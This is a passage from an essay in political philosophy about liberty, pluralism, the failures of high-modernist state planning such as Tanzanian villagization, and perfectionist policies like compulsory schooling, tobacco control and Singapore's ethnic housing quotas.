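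These are examples of large reforms that were not utopian, but a government that leads people down into a valley has to know that the higher hill is really there, and Popper doubted that it could. Roosevelt and Attlee also had to face voters while their reforms were under way, and Attlee lost office in 1951. Prohibition complicates Popper's contrast between piecemeal and utopian reform in a different way. It looks piecemeal because it attacked one evil and left most other institutions alone, but its supporters were imposing an ideal of the sober citizen on a whole country. People can disagree about which evils are urgent almost as deeply as they disagree about ideals. Prohibition was less dangerous than a utopian project because Americans could see what it did and repeal it.

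### Inner obstacles and the meaning of freedom

The driver who wants to stop smoking seems to lack some kind of freedom, which would be a problem for Berlin if his argument showed that positive liberty is a fraud. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made this reply in his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*. On a purely negative view, freedom depends on how many options are open to a person. Taylor thinks that being free also means directing one's own life, which requires self-understanding and self-control. Some desires stop us from doing what matters more to us. The driver's craving keeps her from her appointment just as a roadblock would, and she would be freer without the craving.

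Taylor seems right about her, but her case supports only step 2. She sees the craving as an obstacle, so nobody else has to tell her which self is the real one. The harder case is someone who doesn't see it as an obstacle and may be wrong. A friend might understand such a person better than she understands herself, but taking away her car keys would still be coercion, however good the friend's reason.

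Berlin accepted that inner obstacles such as obsessions, fears and neuroses can limit a person's freedom. Cole thinks Berlin's real disagreement with Taylor was about human nature. Berlin wrote in 1994 that Taylor believed people have ends set by their nature, which they can pursue freely only in a rational society, and added, "I wish I could believe this but I do not."

Another philosopher, John Christman, tries to keep positive liberty without any doctrine about how people should live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looks at how someone came to have a desire and ignores its content. A woman who follows her community's strict religious rules is free if she weighed them against other reasonable options, and unfree if her desire to conform came from indoctrination or deceit. On this account, forcing her to live differently can never make her freer, which blocks step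 5. It also means a campaign like thought reform could not make people free by producing sincere converts. A state could still use taxes to fund education or subsidize alternatives, so some conflict with negative liberty remains.

The American philosopher Gerald MacCallum thought it was a mistake to divide freedom into negative and positive kinds. *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967) argues that there is only one concept of freedom and that it always has three terms. Someone is free *from* some obstacle *to* do or become something. People who seem to be using different concepts are really disagreeing about who the agent is, what counts as an obstacle, or which goals matter. The driver is free from roadblocks to reach the tobacconist, but her craving leaves her unfree to catch her train.

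MacCallum's formula helps clarify political claims about freedom. Stalin promised peasants freedom from landlords and kulaks to become prosperous on collective farms. A peasant who complained that he was not free from officials to farm his own plot was naming a different obstacle and goal. Both claims make sense, and each can be true or false. The formula does not remove the danger that worried Berlin, but it shows where it arises. In steps 3 and 5, someone quietly changes the first term, so that "the peasant" no longer means the man who is objecting.

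Berlin's lecture treats positive and negative liberty as ultimate values, each with "an equal right to be classed among the deepest interests of mankind", though readers have often taken him to reject positive liberty altogether. In a later interview that Cole quotes, he said he had never meant to attack positive liberty and that it was his fault for not making himself clear. He also said that negative liberty, taken to its extreme, had led to small children working in nineteenth-century coal mines. He thought people had misused both ideals, but that positive liberty had been "distorted more disastrously".

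### Whether pluralism supports liberalism

Berlin writes as if pluralism entails a measure of negative liberty. Since good things conflict, people have to choose between them, and so they value the freedom to choose. But it does not follow that each person must choose for himself. A government could accept that equality and enterprise are both real goods, choose equality for everybody, and regret what was lost. Pluralism gives Berlin no general ranking of goods to show that the government should have put liberty first. He says himself that most people at most times have been willing to give up liberty for security, status or prosperity, and that his ideal may be only the "late fruit of our declining capitalist civilization".

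Berlin's case for liberalism also relies on the belief that choosing one's own ends is part of being human. He writes that blocking every door but one, however noble the view beyond it, denies that a man has a life of his own to live. This is a belief about what a good human life contains, as Berlin more or less admits. He defends compulsory schooling and the ban on public executions because he thinks ignorance and cruel pleasures are worse for people than the restraint needed to prevent them. He says such judgements rest on a vision of a fulfilled human life.

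Berlin therefore has no general objection to a state that acts on a view of what is good for people, and some pluralists, including the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, defend such a state. But pluralism rules out the claim that one pattern of life contains everything worth having, and that people who have to give up another pattern therefore lose nothing.

### Whether coercion needs monism

Berlin says "one belief, more than any other" is responsible for killing people in the name of great ideals, but he offers little evidence that would settle this causal claim. His own essay mentions several people who believed in some form of harmony and drew peaceful conclusions. Anarchists thought the aims of rational people would fit together so well that nobody would need to enforce rules. John Locke and Adam Smith thought human interests could harmonize, and wanted to protect a large area of private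 life. The Shakers held a single strict ideal, but adults who stopped believing could leave.

Governments can also coerce people on a huge scale without believing in one true good, for ordinary reasons such as the Soviet state's need for grain. Berlin himself describes a ruler who has given up on reason and truth and sees himself as an inspired artist. This ruler shapes people as a painter combines colours, without supposing that they share one true purpose or that his vision is the only correct one.

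Monism gives a ruler a good conscience, because he can believe that his victims lose nothing of real value and that the people who object have not yet understood. This belief probably makes some rulers crueller and more persistent than greed or fear would, but it has no effect unless they already have the means to force others. Berlin finds this point in Benjamin Constant, a French liberal who remembered the Jacobin dictatorship. Constant thought that people who blamed one set of rulers after another were overlooking the accumulation of power itself, because "some weights are too heavy for the human hand".

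## The explanation from unaccountable power

Constant's remark about the accumulation of power suggests another explanation of the disasters. Rulers of every outlook make bad plans, and on this view a bad plan becomes a disaster when the people it harms cannot stop or correct it. Some of Scott's critics in anthropology, history and political science have moved towards this view. They think he attributes too much to "high modernism", because the label makes very different governments look alike and does little to explain how particular officials came to use force.

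### Tanzania as one case among many

Scott blamed the failure of Tanzania's planned villages on "something generic about the projects of the modern developmentalist state". The historian Priya Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, thinks this approach leaves out most of what needs explaining. In her view, if all development programmes are basically the same, Nyerere's beliefs and his country's situation hardly matter. Scholars who take this approach also end up treating African programmes as poor copies of European ones. And because they start from "the state", they overlook conflicts among officials and how villagers used the policy.

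According to Lal, ujamaa combined conflicting ideas. Nyerere admired the traditional extended family, but he also wanted a modern welfare state with schools and clinics. He asked villages to be self-reliant, as the British had with their "self-help" schemes, and he and other party leaders also looked to Mao's China as a model. A 1970 editorial in the ruling party's newspaper warned officials not to attract people to the villages with material promises, but many villagers remember officials making such promises.

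In 2008 Lal and an assistant interviewed elderly people in three villages in Mtwara, a poor region in the southeast. Some women had spent long periods alone on isolated farms while their husbands worked elsewhere, and they said they felt safer in a village, where neighbours would come if they shouted. Some party supporters had moved early so they wouldn't miss any government help. Young party militants had moved other interviewees by force. These people had lost property and farms, and one man called the policy a "new colonialism".

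These are memories from one region, more than thirty years old, and Lal notes that later hardships influenced them, so they cannot show that most people wanted to move. Her account of how people moved is more informative. Before 1973, people who resettled usually moved only a short distance, formed villages of ten to a hundred households, and kept tending their cashew trees. The compulsory programme then required at least 250 households per village, and some people could no longer reach their farms. While villagers could refuse, they made only moves that suited their land, so their freedom to refuse brought local knowledge into the plan without officials having to collect it.

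The political scientist Leander Schneider's book *Government of Development* is about how officials who had promised free choice came to feel entitled to use force. According to a summary by Good Authority, a website on politics, Nyerere at first wanted local communities to have authority and peasants to decide freely. When few of them moved, he concluded that they were stubborn and ignorant, and needed "education and leadership" to understand their own needs. He still ruled out force, but he no longer accepted their refusal. Schneider's explanation resembles Berlin's account of people who claim to know what someone's higher self wants, but Schneider supports his with government archives and interviews.

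Peasants who refused to resettle had few allies. No opposition party could take up their case because Tanzania was a one-party state, which Nyerere defended by arguing that Tanzanians agreed on basic principles. Lal writes that in 1972 the government concentrated powers in regional administrations, bypassing elected local councils. Compulsory resettlement began the next year, although the timing alone does not prove that the reform made it possible.

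Other critics doubt that a single "state" sees and plans. The anthropologist Tania Murray Li, in *Beyond "the State" and Failed Schemes* (2005), points out that scientists, social reformers and charities also try to govern people's lives. Herzfeld's *Political optics and the occlusion of intimate knowledge* (2005) argues that Scott underestimates how often bureaucrats collude with local people and alter the schemes they are supposed to carry out. In Mtwara, for example, some officials recorded existing settlements as new ujamaa villages.

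Bähre and Lecocq (2007), in *The Drama of Development*, add that most African states knew very little about their populations. Censuses were incomplete, land records were poor, and tax systems barely worked. But a government that cannot count its people may still be able to move them by force, so legibility may matter less to such disasters than Scott thought.

### Markets and companies

In his review *Smelling Like a Market* (2001), the anthropologist Fernando Coronil developed Scott's brief comparison between large firms and states, arguing that markets do comparable damage. Henry Farrell also thought Scott should have developed his criticism of big business. But in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007), on the blog Crooked Timber, he argued that Scott's book was mainly part of a quarrel within the left between grand planners and people who distrusted them.

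Scott later gave his own example, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Scott versus Hayek* (2010). Farmers around Chicago once grew many varieties of grain, but the city's large granaries sorted it all into two or three grades for shipping. Farmers responded by growing the same crop everywhere, without any government order to do so. Reamer (2024), in *Markets and Metis*, finds the same simplification in prices. Someone who buys eggs from a neighbour can see how she keeps her chickens, while a supermarket customer sees only a price and perhaps a vague label. Hayek praised prices for passing on only the most essential information. Reamer replies that people can disagree about which information is essential, and that the question is partly political.

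The anthropologist James Ferguson thinks the comparison between states and companies is misleading. In *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005) he describes Angola, which was then producing about a million barrels of oil a day, almost all offshore. The government received about $5 billion a year from oil, yet the country ranked 161st of 173 on the United Nations index of human development. Foreign oil workers lived in a gated compound surrounded by land mines from the civil war, and travelled to and from the airport by helicopter. In Zambia, by contrast, copper mining companies had once built whole towns with schools, hospitals and cinemas, and run classes to turn miners' wives into "modern mothers".

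Unlike the copper companies in Zambia, the oil companies in Angola had no idea of how local people should live, but Angolans gained little from being left alone. A government funded by offshore oil needs little from its citizens, so they have little to bargain with. Angola is therefore a good example of unaccountable power, and it shows that such power need not lead to an attempt to remake people. An explanation of villagization in Tanzania must therefore also include what Nyerere wanted.

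Scott replied in the same 2005 issue of *American Anthropologist*, in an afterword that Preserved Stories quotes at length in *The link between James C. Scott's Seeing Like a State*. He called Ferguson "absolutely right" about oil, but said Ferguson had picked the industry that best suited his argument. Plantations need control over much more land and labour, and companies that sell cars or hamburgers need an orderly society full of customers. He conceded that perhaps a billion people in China and India were irrelevant to current plans for growth. Officials might watch them for signs of unrest, but had no plans to improve them.

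### Plans that nobody can stop

The best-known evidence for the explanation from power comes from the Indian economist Amartya Sen. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he argued that no functioning democracy, rich or poor, has ever had a famine. Famines are usually easy to prevent, he wrote, because they seldom threaten more than a tenth of the population, and a government can give those people paid work so that they can buy food. Rulers do not go hungry themselves, so they have a strong reason to prevent one only if they face elections and critical newspapers. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, an elected government employed millions on public works and prevented a famine.

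Newspapers and opposition parties also tell a government what is happening. During the Great Leap Forward, Sen wrote, inflated local reports made the authorities in Beijing believe they had 100 million tons more grain than they did. Mao told party officials in 1962 that without democracy they would not know what was going on below them. Sen's argument here overlaps with Scott's and Hayek's, but the missing knowledge was of a different kind, since any villager could have said that there was nothing to eat. The leaders did not know because their power made it dangerous to tell them.

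Farrell (2008), in *Seeing Like "Seeing Like a State"*, uses John Brewer's history of the British excise, a tax on goods such as soap and leather, to show that official measurement can also restrain rulers. Scott had written as if legibility always strengthens whoever is at the centre. Manufacturers tried to hide their methods from the tax office, as Scott would expect, but lobbyists also learned to use official statistics against the government. Wire drawers, for example, cited figures on poor relief to argue for repealing the duty on gold and silver wire. A reader objected that Scott was mainly worried about states without a free public life. Farrell replied that the passage he was criticizing concerned legibility in general, but he agreed that figures restrain a government only where people can use them in public argument.

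Sen's claim about famine is true by definition if a government that lets people starve does not count as a "functioning" democracy. Critics such as the political scientist Olivier Rubin point to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Scholars dispute how many died, but it was far fewer than the millions who died in China and the Soviet Union. Democracies also tend to be richer, which may explain part of the pattern, although India was very poor when it stopped having great famines. These objections do not refute the more modest claim that democracies rarely let people die of hunger on a huge scale.

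Elections protect people from a government's plan only if those people can vote. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, although Ireland had newspapers and elected members of parliament. Few Irish people could vote, and ministers answered mainly to voters in Britain. Southern Rhodesia in the 1950s also had an elected parliament, but hardly any Africans could vote for it, and its government tried to make African farmers change how they used their land. Bähre and Lecocq, summarizing research by the historian Guy Thompson, report that officials were obsessed with digging contours across the fields, while farmers said they had always had good harvests without them. Rural resistance and urban nationalism still forced the administration to give up the programme eventually.

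Democracies are also much worse at dealing with slow harm. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that if India had had China's death rate, it would have avoided more deaths every eight years than China's great famine caused in total. They attributed these extra deaths to ordinary poverty and poor health care. Journalists report on crowds of starving people, but seldom on children who are slightly underfed for years. Elections may therefore do little about a plan whose harm is small each year or takes decades to appear, as it did in the German spruce forests.

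### What this leaves of Scott's account

Scott can accept most of this, because two of his four conditions for disaster, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society, already concern power. In a review of the book for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, the economist Deepak Lal called the list "fairly uncontroversial" but complained that Scott had still not found a systematic cause. The cause Lal proposed was also an idea, the belief that a state should be a joint enterprise with a purpose of its own.

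For Scott, power allows officials to carry out a plan that would work badly anyway. But in a 2007 article that Bähre and Lecocq summarize, Schneider argues that authoritarian rule was itself a central part of what went wrong in Tanzania. Force made villagers resentful, and many left the new villages, which undermined the project. Their leaving also weakened the occasional protests, because fewer people remained who might have joined in. If Schneider is right, even a plan based on excellent agricultural advice could have failed once officials imposed it on people who did not want it.

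The change in Mtwara in 1973 is some evidence for both men's explanations. Compulsion began at the same time as the move to much larger villages farther from people's fields, so nobody can say how much harm each did. But the two were connected, because families had mostly avoided such moves when they had a choice. Voluntary resettlement would probably have produced fewer and smaller villages, whatever the planners intended.

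Scott answered Li's emphasis on local variety by comparing development to a battle. He wrote that any single skirmish looks confused, but that from a distance "large patterns of change can be discerned". Bähre and Lecocq wonder whether the skirmishes might be the pattern. Scott was not hostile to such detailed work, and in an endorsement on AbeBooks he placed Schneider's book "atop the mountain" of studies of villagization. His method is a reasonable way to find what Soviet and Tanzanian villages had in common, but the common pattern may come partly from how he chose his cases.

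### Counting only the failures

Scott, whose subtitle is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, chose schemes that had failed and looked for what they shared. This is a sensible way to learn how disasters happen, but it cannot show how often ambitious plans end in disaster. Suppose historians found thirty disasters that all met his four conditions. The disaster rate would be 75% if governments had tried forty plans under those conditions, but only 7.5% if they had tried four hundred.

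A disaster on the same scale under a government that people could vote out would count against the theory, because it would show that such disasters don't require authoritarian rule. But only a comparison with successful plans can show whether high modernism made failure more likely, since some of those, such as compulsory schooling and mass vaccination, also depend on registers, experts and uniform rules.

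*Scott's social imagination* (2010) offers a partial defence by treating Scott's book as an interpretation of particular cases rather than a hypothesis to test by its predictions. Readers can check directly, for instance, whether Le Corbusier's drawings and writings express the outlook that Scott attributes to him. This is a fair answer to doubts about Scott's account of a single city or farm, but it does not help anyone judge how risky the next plan is.

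Bähre and Lecocq identify a further difficulty, which a larger sample would not remove. Scott can attribute a planned village's failure to the plan's neglect of local knowledge, and its success to residents who quietly broke the rules. Both explanations may be true, but then no success could count in a planner's favour. Li suggests asking what a scheme did instead of why it failed, which would at least allow for mixed results. In a Cape Town housing project that Bähre studied, for example, officials kept orderly records and built the houses, but people then fought violently over who was entitled to them.

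The explanation from power needs the same kind of comparison, and Sen comes closer to providing it because he looked at both countries that had famines and countries that avoided them. Most dictatorships in most years have no famine either, so unaccountable rule raises the risk without making disaster likely in any given year. Famine is also unusually easy to count. Sen's comparison would miss a project that left people safe and fed but lonelier, or cut off from work they loved, whatever the form of government.

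## The defence of states that promote good lives

None of these explanations shows that a government does harm whenever it favours some ways of living over others. The pluralist Joseph Raz made the best-known case for this practice in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He starts from the ideal that people should shape their own lives, which most liberal opponents of state perfectionism share.

### Raz's argument

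Raz calls a person autonomous if they are at least part author of their own life and shape it through their choices over time. He thinks autonomy is central to a good life, at least in modern societies. In Marshall's interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, the philosopher Jonathan Quong, one of Raz's critics, sets out the conditions for autonomy: the mental abilities to understand one's choices, an adequate range of varied options, and enough independence from coercion and manipulation.

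Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. If a man spends his days tormenting a neighbour, having freely chosen to do so does not make his life better. A government therefore has no reason to keep bad options open merely to give people more choice.

Good options often need support. A girl cannot choose to become an orchestral violinist in a country with no orchestras or music teachers, even if no one interferes with her. Raz feared that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". He concluded that governments should use subsidies, taxes and public institutions to sustain worthwhile ways of living and discourage worthless ones.

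Raz does not recommend one approved way of life. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, writing about *Ethics in the Public Domain* in the London Review of Books, explains that for Raz governments cannot make people's lives good and can only give as many people as possible a range of valuable options from which to make something of their lives.

Raz also rules out most coercion. In *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of the book, he accepts a version of the harm principle, John Stuart Mill's rule that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Raz's version includes harm to oneself and defines harm as damage to someone's autonomy. Stopping an assault restricts the attacker but can leave people with more autonomy overall. Jailing a man for a worthless pastime reduces autonomy, because the pastime took away nobody's autonomy and prison takes away his good options along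 with the bad one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) points out that the argument that punishment deprives people of worthwhile options works for prison but not for milder penalties. The English footballer Jermaine Pennant still had worthwhile options when he played in a top-division match wearing an electronic tag as part of his sentence for drink-driving. A small fine for smoking might even cost a smoker less than the tax on cigarettes. Raz answers that coercion expresses contempt, because it does serious damage so often that people have come to see it as an insult even when it does very little. But this depends on local convention, and few drivers seem to feel insulted by a fine for not wearing a seatbelt.

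Quong supports the objection with an imaginary case in which a government hypnotizes people so that they never even think of a bad option. Nobody would go to prison or lose a good option, yet the hypnosis would be grossly illiberal. If Raz objects that hypnosis is manipulative, Quong replies that subsidies are too. Raz must then allow either much less perfectionism than he wants or much more interference.

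This dilemma seems less serious for subsidies than Quong suggests. Someone who sees a cheap theatre ticket can work out why it is cheap and stay at home, while a hypnotized person cannot refuse. The dilemma is more serious for heavy taxes on things officials disapprove of, which work much like fines. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz also goes too far in claiming that bad options make no difference to the value of autonomy, as *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues. A recovering gambler who walks past the casino every evening has achieved something he could not have achieved in a town without one.

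### Whether a state can be neutral

Some perfectionists argue that governments cannot avoid influencing how people live. The philosopher George Sher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that every government, intentionally or not, gives its citizens incentives and shapes their preferences in ways that bypass reasoning. He concludes that producing these effects on purpose does not in itself reduce anyone's autonomy further. Steven Wall extends the argument to what he calls the ethical environment, the options and pressures that surround everyone in a society. A government that leaves this environment alone still allows it to continue. If tobacco companies advertise to teenagers, for example, a government that does not intervene may leave the teenagers less able to think clearly about smoking.

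Defenders of neutrality seldom ask that policies affect all ways of life equally, and Sher is right that no policy does. Most want officials to stop justifying laws by ideals that reasonable people dispute, which officials can do even though every new motorway changes how people live. Defenders of neutrality also care about intentions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted that nobody escapes the influence of other people's ideas about how to live, but he thought that influence should come from millions of separate decisions, not from a majority using the state.

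Perfectionists therefore also need to show that neutrality is undesirable. Their opponents often say that an activity cannot improve someone's life unless she sees its value herself. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka writes, "No life goes better by being led from the outside". This objection is convincing about prayer, which does little for someone who prays only under threat. Thomas Hurka, a Canadian perfectionist, replies that it is much weaker against a ban on a worthless activity, because people can still choose among the remaining ones for their own reasons. By that standard, forcing people onto a collective farm is worse than banning one vice, because they are told what to do for most of the day.

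Wall thinks that supporters of neutrality value agreement too highly, but he proposes a limited form of neutrality himself. Where people in a society follow several ideals of life that reason cannot rank, the state should treat those ideals evenly. Much of what Stalin and Nyerere did would have violated even this rule, since neither had shown that a family farming its own plot lived worse than one in a collective or a planned village.

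### The reply from reasonable disagreement

Many liberals, following the American philosopher John Rawls, accept that some lives may be better than others but do not want the state to judge which. They expect people in any free country to keep disagreeing about how to live, even when everyone reasons carefully and in good faith. Because laws bind everyone, they argue, respect for citizens requires officials to justify laws with reasons that people can share despite these disagreements.

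Perfectionists answer that governments owe respect to people, not to their opinions, which they can revise. They argue that a government that gives someone honest reasons for favouring another way of life treats him as someone who can think. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that people's beliefs about how to live are so much a part of their search for meaning that a government that disparages those beliefs tells them they are worth less than other citizens.

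The reach of a rule that protects reasonable beliefs depends on which beliefs count as reasonable. If a belief must survive new evidence and critical reflection, belief in astrology will not qualify, and the state may discourage lives organized around it. If any sincere search for meaning qualifies, the rule protects almost everyone but is hard to explain as respect for people's ability to reason.

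Quong adds that even a subsidy can be condescending. He asks why citizens who already have fair shares of money and rights would need official encouragement to pursue good options. The answer is often that officials doubt their judgement, and he thinks it is presumptively wrong to treat competent adults this way. Raz has a partial answer, because a lone music lover cannot keep an orchestra going, however sound her judgement. But if enough people want the orchestra, a neutral government can also help them pay for it. The real conflict between the two views is over funding an orchestra that hardly anyone wants.

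The perfectionists' best reply is that people disagree about justice as reasonably as they do about the good life, yet liberals still let the state enforce justice. Quong says the disagreements differ in kind. Two people arguing about justice can share the premise that society should be a fair scheme of cooperation between free and equal citizens, while an atheist and a devout Catholic arguing about sex before marriage may share no standard. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* disputes this solution. Part of the contrast follows from Quong's definition of reasonable people as those who accept the shared premise about justice. Still, he has identified a real disadvantage of perfectionism, because a citizen who loses a vote about fairness can sometimes recognize the winners' reasons as her own, and this is less likely when the winners appeal to a religion or an ideal of life that she rejects.

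These arguments do not settle whether governments can promote the good effectively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts doubts about particular goods, for example that states should not try to arrange friendships. The broader doubt is that no state is competent to promote any good directly, but a few successful programmes would be enough to refute it.

### Schools and cigarettes

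Compulsory schooling is the most familiar case. Governments wanted literate workers and citizens, so they combined free schools with a legal duty on parents, usually backed by fines. Britain raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, which made the effects unusually easy to study. The share of children who left at 14 fell from 57 percent to under 10 percent within about three years. The economist Philip Oreopoulos estimated that the extra year considerably raised adult earnings. Later studies found that it helped less than economists first thought. Paul Devereux and Robert Hart used better earnings data and found a gain of 4 to 7 percent for men and none for women, and Damon Clark and Heather Royer found little or no benefit to health.

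People have objected less to schooling than to the state's control over what children learn. In 1922 Oregon's voters required nearly all children to attend public schools, which would have closed Catholic schools. The US Supreme Court overturned the law in 1925. The Court accepted that a state may require education, but denied that a state has any general power to "standardize its children".

Tobacco control uses measures such as taxes, health warnings, advertising bans, age limits and smoke-free buildings to keep people from starting to smoke and to help smokers quit. In the United States, about 42 percent of adults smoked in 1965 and under 12 percent did in 2022. The biostatistician Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented eight million early deaths there since 1964, although nearly 18 million people had died from smoking in the same period. They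 compared the actual record with a model in which smoking habits had continued as before. Their total therefore includes people who quit simply because they learned that cigarettes cause cancer, a decision that owed more to information than to pressure.

Critics object that tobacco taxes take a larger share of poor people's incomes, and that some smokers know the risks and prefer to smoke. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2005 that higher cigarette taxes raised the reported happiness of people likely to smoke. If they are right, many of these people probably wanted help to stop. The philosopher Robert Adams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, approves of the taxes but thinks serious criminal penalties for possessing tobacco would be wrong.

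### Singapore's housing quotas

Singapore's government went further and regulated the ethnic mix of people's neighbours. About four in five residents live in public housing, where the state sells most of the flats. By the late 1980s, as owners resold their flats, ethnic groups were gathering in particular towns. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) reports that Malays were 30 percent of residents in places such as Bedok and Tampines, twice their share of the population. In 1989 the government capped the share of flats that each ethnic group could own in every block and neighbourhood. The limits are somewhat above each group's national share. Once Chinese households own 87 percent of the flats in a block, a Malay owner there may sell to another Malay family but not to a Chinese one.

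Desmond Lee, the national development minister, defended the quotas in a debate whose record the opposition leader Pritam Singh (2021) published in *Parliament*. Lee said that 35 of 125 neighbourhoods (28 percent) had reached at least one limit in 1989, compared with 24 of 173 (14 percent) in 2021. But the share of individual blocks at a limit rose from 24.4 percent in 1989 to 30.8 percent in 2025, according to Leong (2026) in *Tracking Ethnic Integration Policy*. The rule restricts further concentration in blocks at a limit, so the increase suggests that people still tend to cluster after more than three decades, though it does not show that the quotas failed to mix them.

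The economist Maisy Wong's *Do people tend to live within their own ethnic groups?* (2013) gives a better reason to think the quotas might serve residents' own wishes. She matched more than 500,000 phone book names to ethnic groups and studied where people chose to live. All groups wanted neighbours of their own ethnicity, but once they had enough, they preferred newcomers from other groups. Each family that moves changes the mix for everyone else, so separate choices can produce more segregation than most people want, and a quota can prevent this. By her estimate, only about a third of neighbourhoods were close to the best mix under the policy.

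Singapore's ethnic housing quotas impose costs on some flat owners. *Estimating the Distortionary Effects of Ethnic Quotas in Singapore Using Housing Transactions* (Wong, 2013) reports price differences of 3 to 5 percent between blocks at a quota limit and similar blocks just below one, and selling times 1 to 1.4 months longer. Minority owners in mostly Chinese blocks suffer most, because they lose the largest group of buyers. The government began offering to buy back some of these flats in 2022. Singh's Workers' Party has called for abolishing the quotas since 2006, arguing that Singaporeans no longer need them to live in harmony. Leong, who supports the policy, warns that people can live side by side and still avoid one another. The quotas have put people of different groups in the same buildings, but the evidence that this made them friendlier is much weaker.

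### Tanzania's shared identity

Many critics of the Tanzanian government that forced peasants into villages acknowledge that it succeeded in making one nation from more than a hundred ethnic groups. It promoted Swahili as a common language, taught a national and pan-African history in schools, and replaced traditional chiefs with elected village councils. In *Tribe or Nation?* (2004), the economist Edward Miguel compared the results with those in neighbouring Kenya, whose leaders did much less to build a shared national identity. He chose Busia district in Kenya and Meatu district in Tanzania, which had similar histories until colonial officials drew a border through the region.

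In Busia, ethnically mixed communities raised about 25 percent less money per primary-school pupil than communities with a single ethnic group. In Meatu the difference was close to zero. The pattern was similar for school buildings and wells. Miguel also checked nine current textbooks and found that the Tanzanian ones used the word "Africa" or "African" more than twice as often as the others.

This evidence is suggestive but weak, as Miguel admits. He studied only two districts, one with twice the rainfall of the other, and had no data from before the two governments' policies diverged. He thinks victory over Uganda in 1979 is unlikely to explain Tanzania's unity, because the war lasted three months and was followed by a ruinous occupation. *The political economy of nation formation in modern Tanzania* argues that the country was stable mainly because labour and capital were scarce and fairly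 equally spread, which left groups with less to fight over.

A larger study, *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025), supports Miguel on identity, but its political findings are more worrying. People who had attended primary school during the programme, in districts where officials had resettled more families, later identified more strongly with Tanzania than with their ethnic group. Men among them were also more likely to marry outside their group. But these former pupils were more willing to accept one-party rule, and they trusted other ethnic groups no more than anyone else did. Communities in Meatu may therefore have cooperated over schools without much general trust. *Tribe, Nation or Literacy?* (2013) argues that the language policy helped build the nation but probably held back the economy, because pupils did not study English seriously until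 secondary school.

### What separates these programmes from the disasters

Like Scott's failures, these four successes were selected for their outcome, so they cannot show how often such programmes work. They can still help test some explanations of why these programmes did not end in catastrophe.

Three of these policies changed things slowly. Legislators tightened tobacco laws over half a century, and Britain raised the school leaving age by one year. Singapore's 1989 housing quotas evicted nobody and took effect only as people bought and sold flats. The slow pace gave officials time to notice harm, such as the losses of minority sellers. Tanzania, by contrast, moved most of its rural people within a few years. Its schools strengthened national identity, but the haste badly damaged farming.

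Measurement helped most where officials could count the thing they cared about. Deaths from lung cancer are a fairly direct measure of whether tobacco control is working. The ethnic mix of a housing block is only a proxy for good relations between neighbours, and a government that tracked nothing else could repeat the German foresters' mistake of attending only to what was in their tables.

The chance to opt out also varied. A smoker can pay the tax and keep smoking. Parents in many countries can choose a religious school or teach their children at home. Singaporeans can avoid the quotas by buying a private flat, but only if they can afford one. Tanzanian villagers in the mid-1970s mostly could not opt out.

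Allowing many acceptable ways to comply probably matters most, because officials then need to know less. A man who gives up cigarettes can spend his evenings in church, at a bar or repairing motorcycles. A mixed block of flats can house all kinds of families. Members of a collective farm had far fewer choices. Raz's moral principle that people need many good options is therefore also a practical safeguard against officials' ignorance.

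### Whether the programmes are perfectionist at all

A liberal can accept all these results and deny that they support Raz. Tobacco control prevents disease, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, and protects people from others' smoke. Schools give children resources for whatever life they choose later, and Quong himself allows paternalism towards young children. Singapore's leaders remembered the race riots of 1964 and wanted to prevent more. Tanzania's leaders feared that their new country would break apart.

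The objection is strongest for tobacco, because a government could justify almost all of an anti-smoking programme by health and informed choice without calling a smoker's life worse. Schooling is more mixed. Reading and arithmetic are useful in nearly any life, but a school that makes every pupil study poetry is acting on a view about what is worth knowing.

Singapore and Tanzania are harder to describe as neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a state that promotes one religion to keep the peace. Such a state has a neutral purpose but still favours one way of living to achieve it. Similarly, Lee wanted children to grow up seeing their neighbours' festivals and funerals, and he called the quotas "an intrusive social policy". Nyerere's government wanted people to think of themselves as Tanzanians first. Officials adopted both policies partly to keep the peace, but they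 also thought that living together as one people was better than living apart.

The four cases therefore refute the claim that states always cause disaster when they deliberately change how people live. They give less support to the claim that states can judge which lives are better, because the policies with the clearest benefits relied least on that judgement. Subsidies for art or parks would test Raz more directly, but their effect on the quality of people's lives is harder to measure than a fall in lung cancer.

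### When people come to share the value

An ideal can stop feeling like an imposition once most people hold it. In a government survey that Lee cited, more than 60 percent of Singaporeans agreed that the quotas were an important way to promote integration, and fewer than 10 percent disagreed. Support was similar in every ethnic group. If a way of living can improve a person's life only when she endorses it, a policy that did her no good at first might do so later, once she endorses it.

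People's later agreement with a policy is poor evidence that officials were right, since the policy may have produced the agreement. Tanzanians who studied the new curriculum as children approve more of one-party rule, but their approval is hardly independent evidence for the party that wrote the curriculum. A former smoker's gratitude for an anti-smoking campaign is better evidence, because she remembers smoking, can compare it with her life now, and can still buy cigarettes if she thinks the campaign misled her.

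Singapore is an intermediate case. Many citizens have never lived without the ethnic housing quotas, but they can hear members of parliament argue for abolishing them. Public support also does not compensate a Malay owner who must accept a lower price for her flat because of the quotas. She may firmly believe in mixed neighbourhoods and still think it unfair that they cost her more than they cost her Chinese neighbours.

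## Why collectivized farming failed

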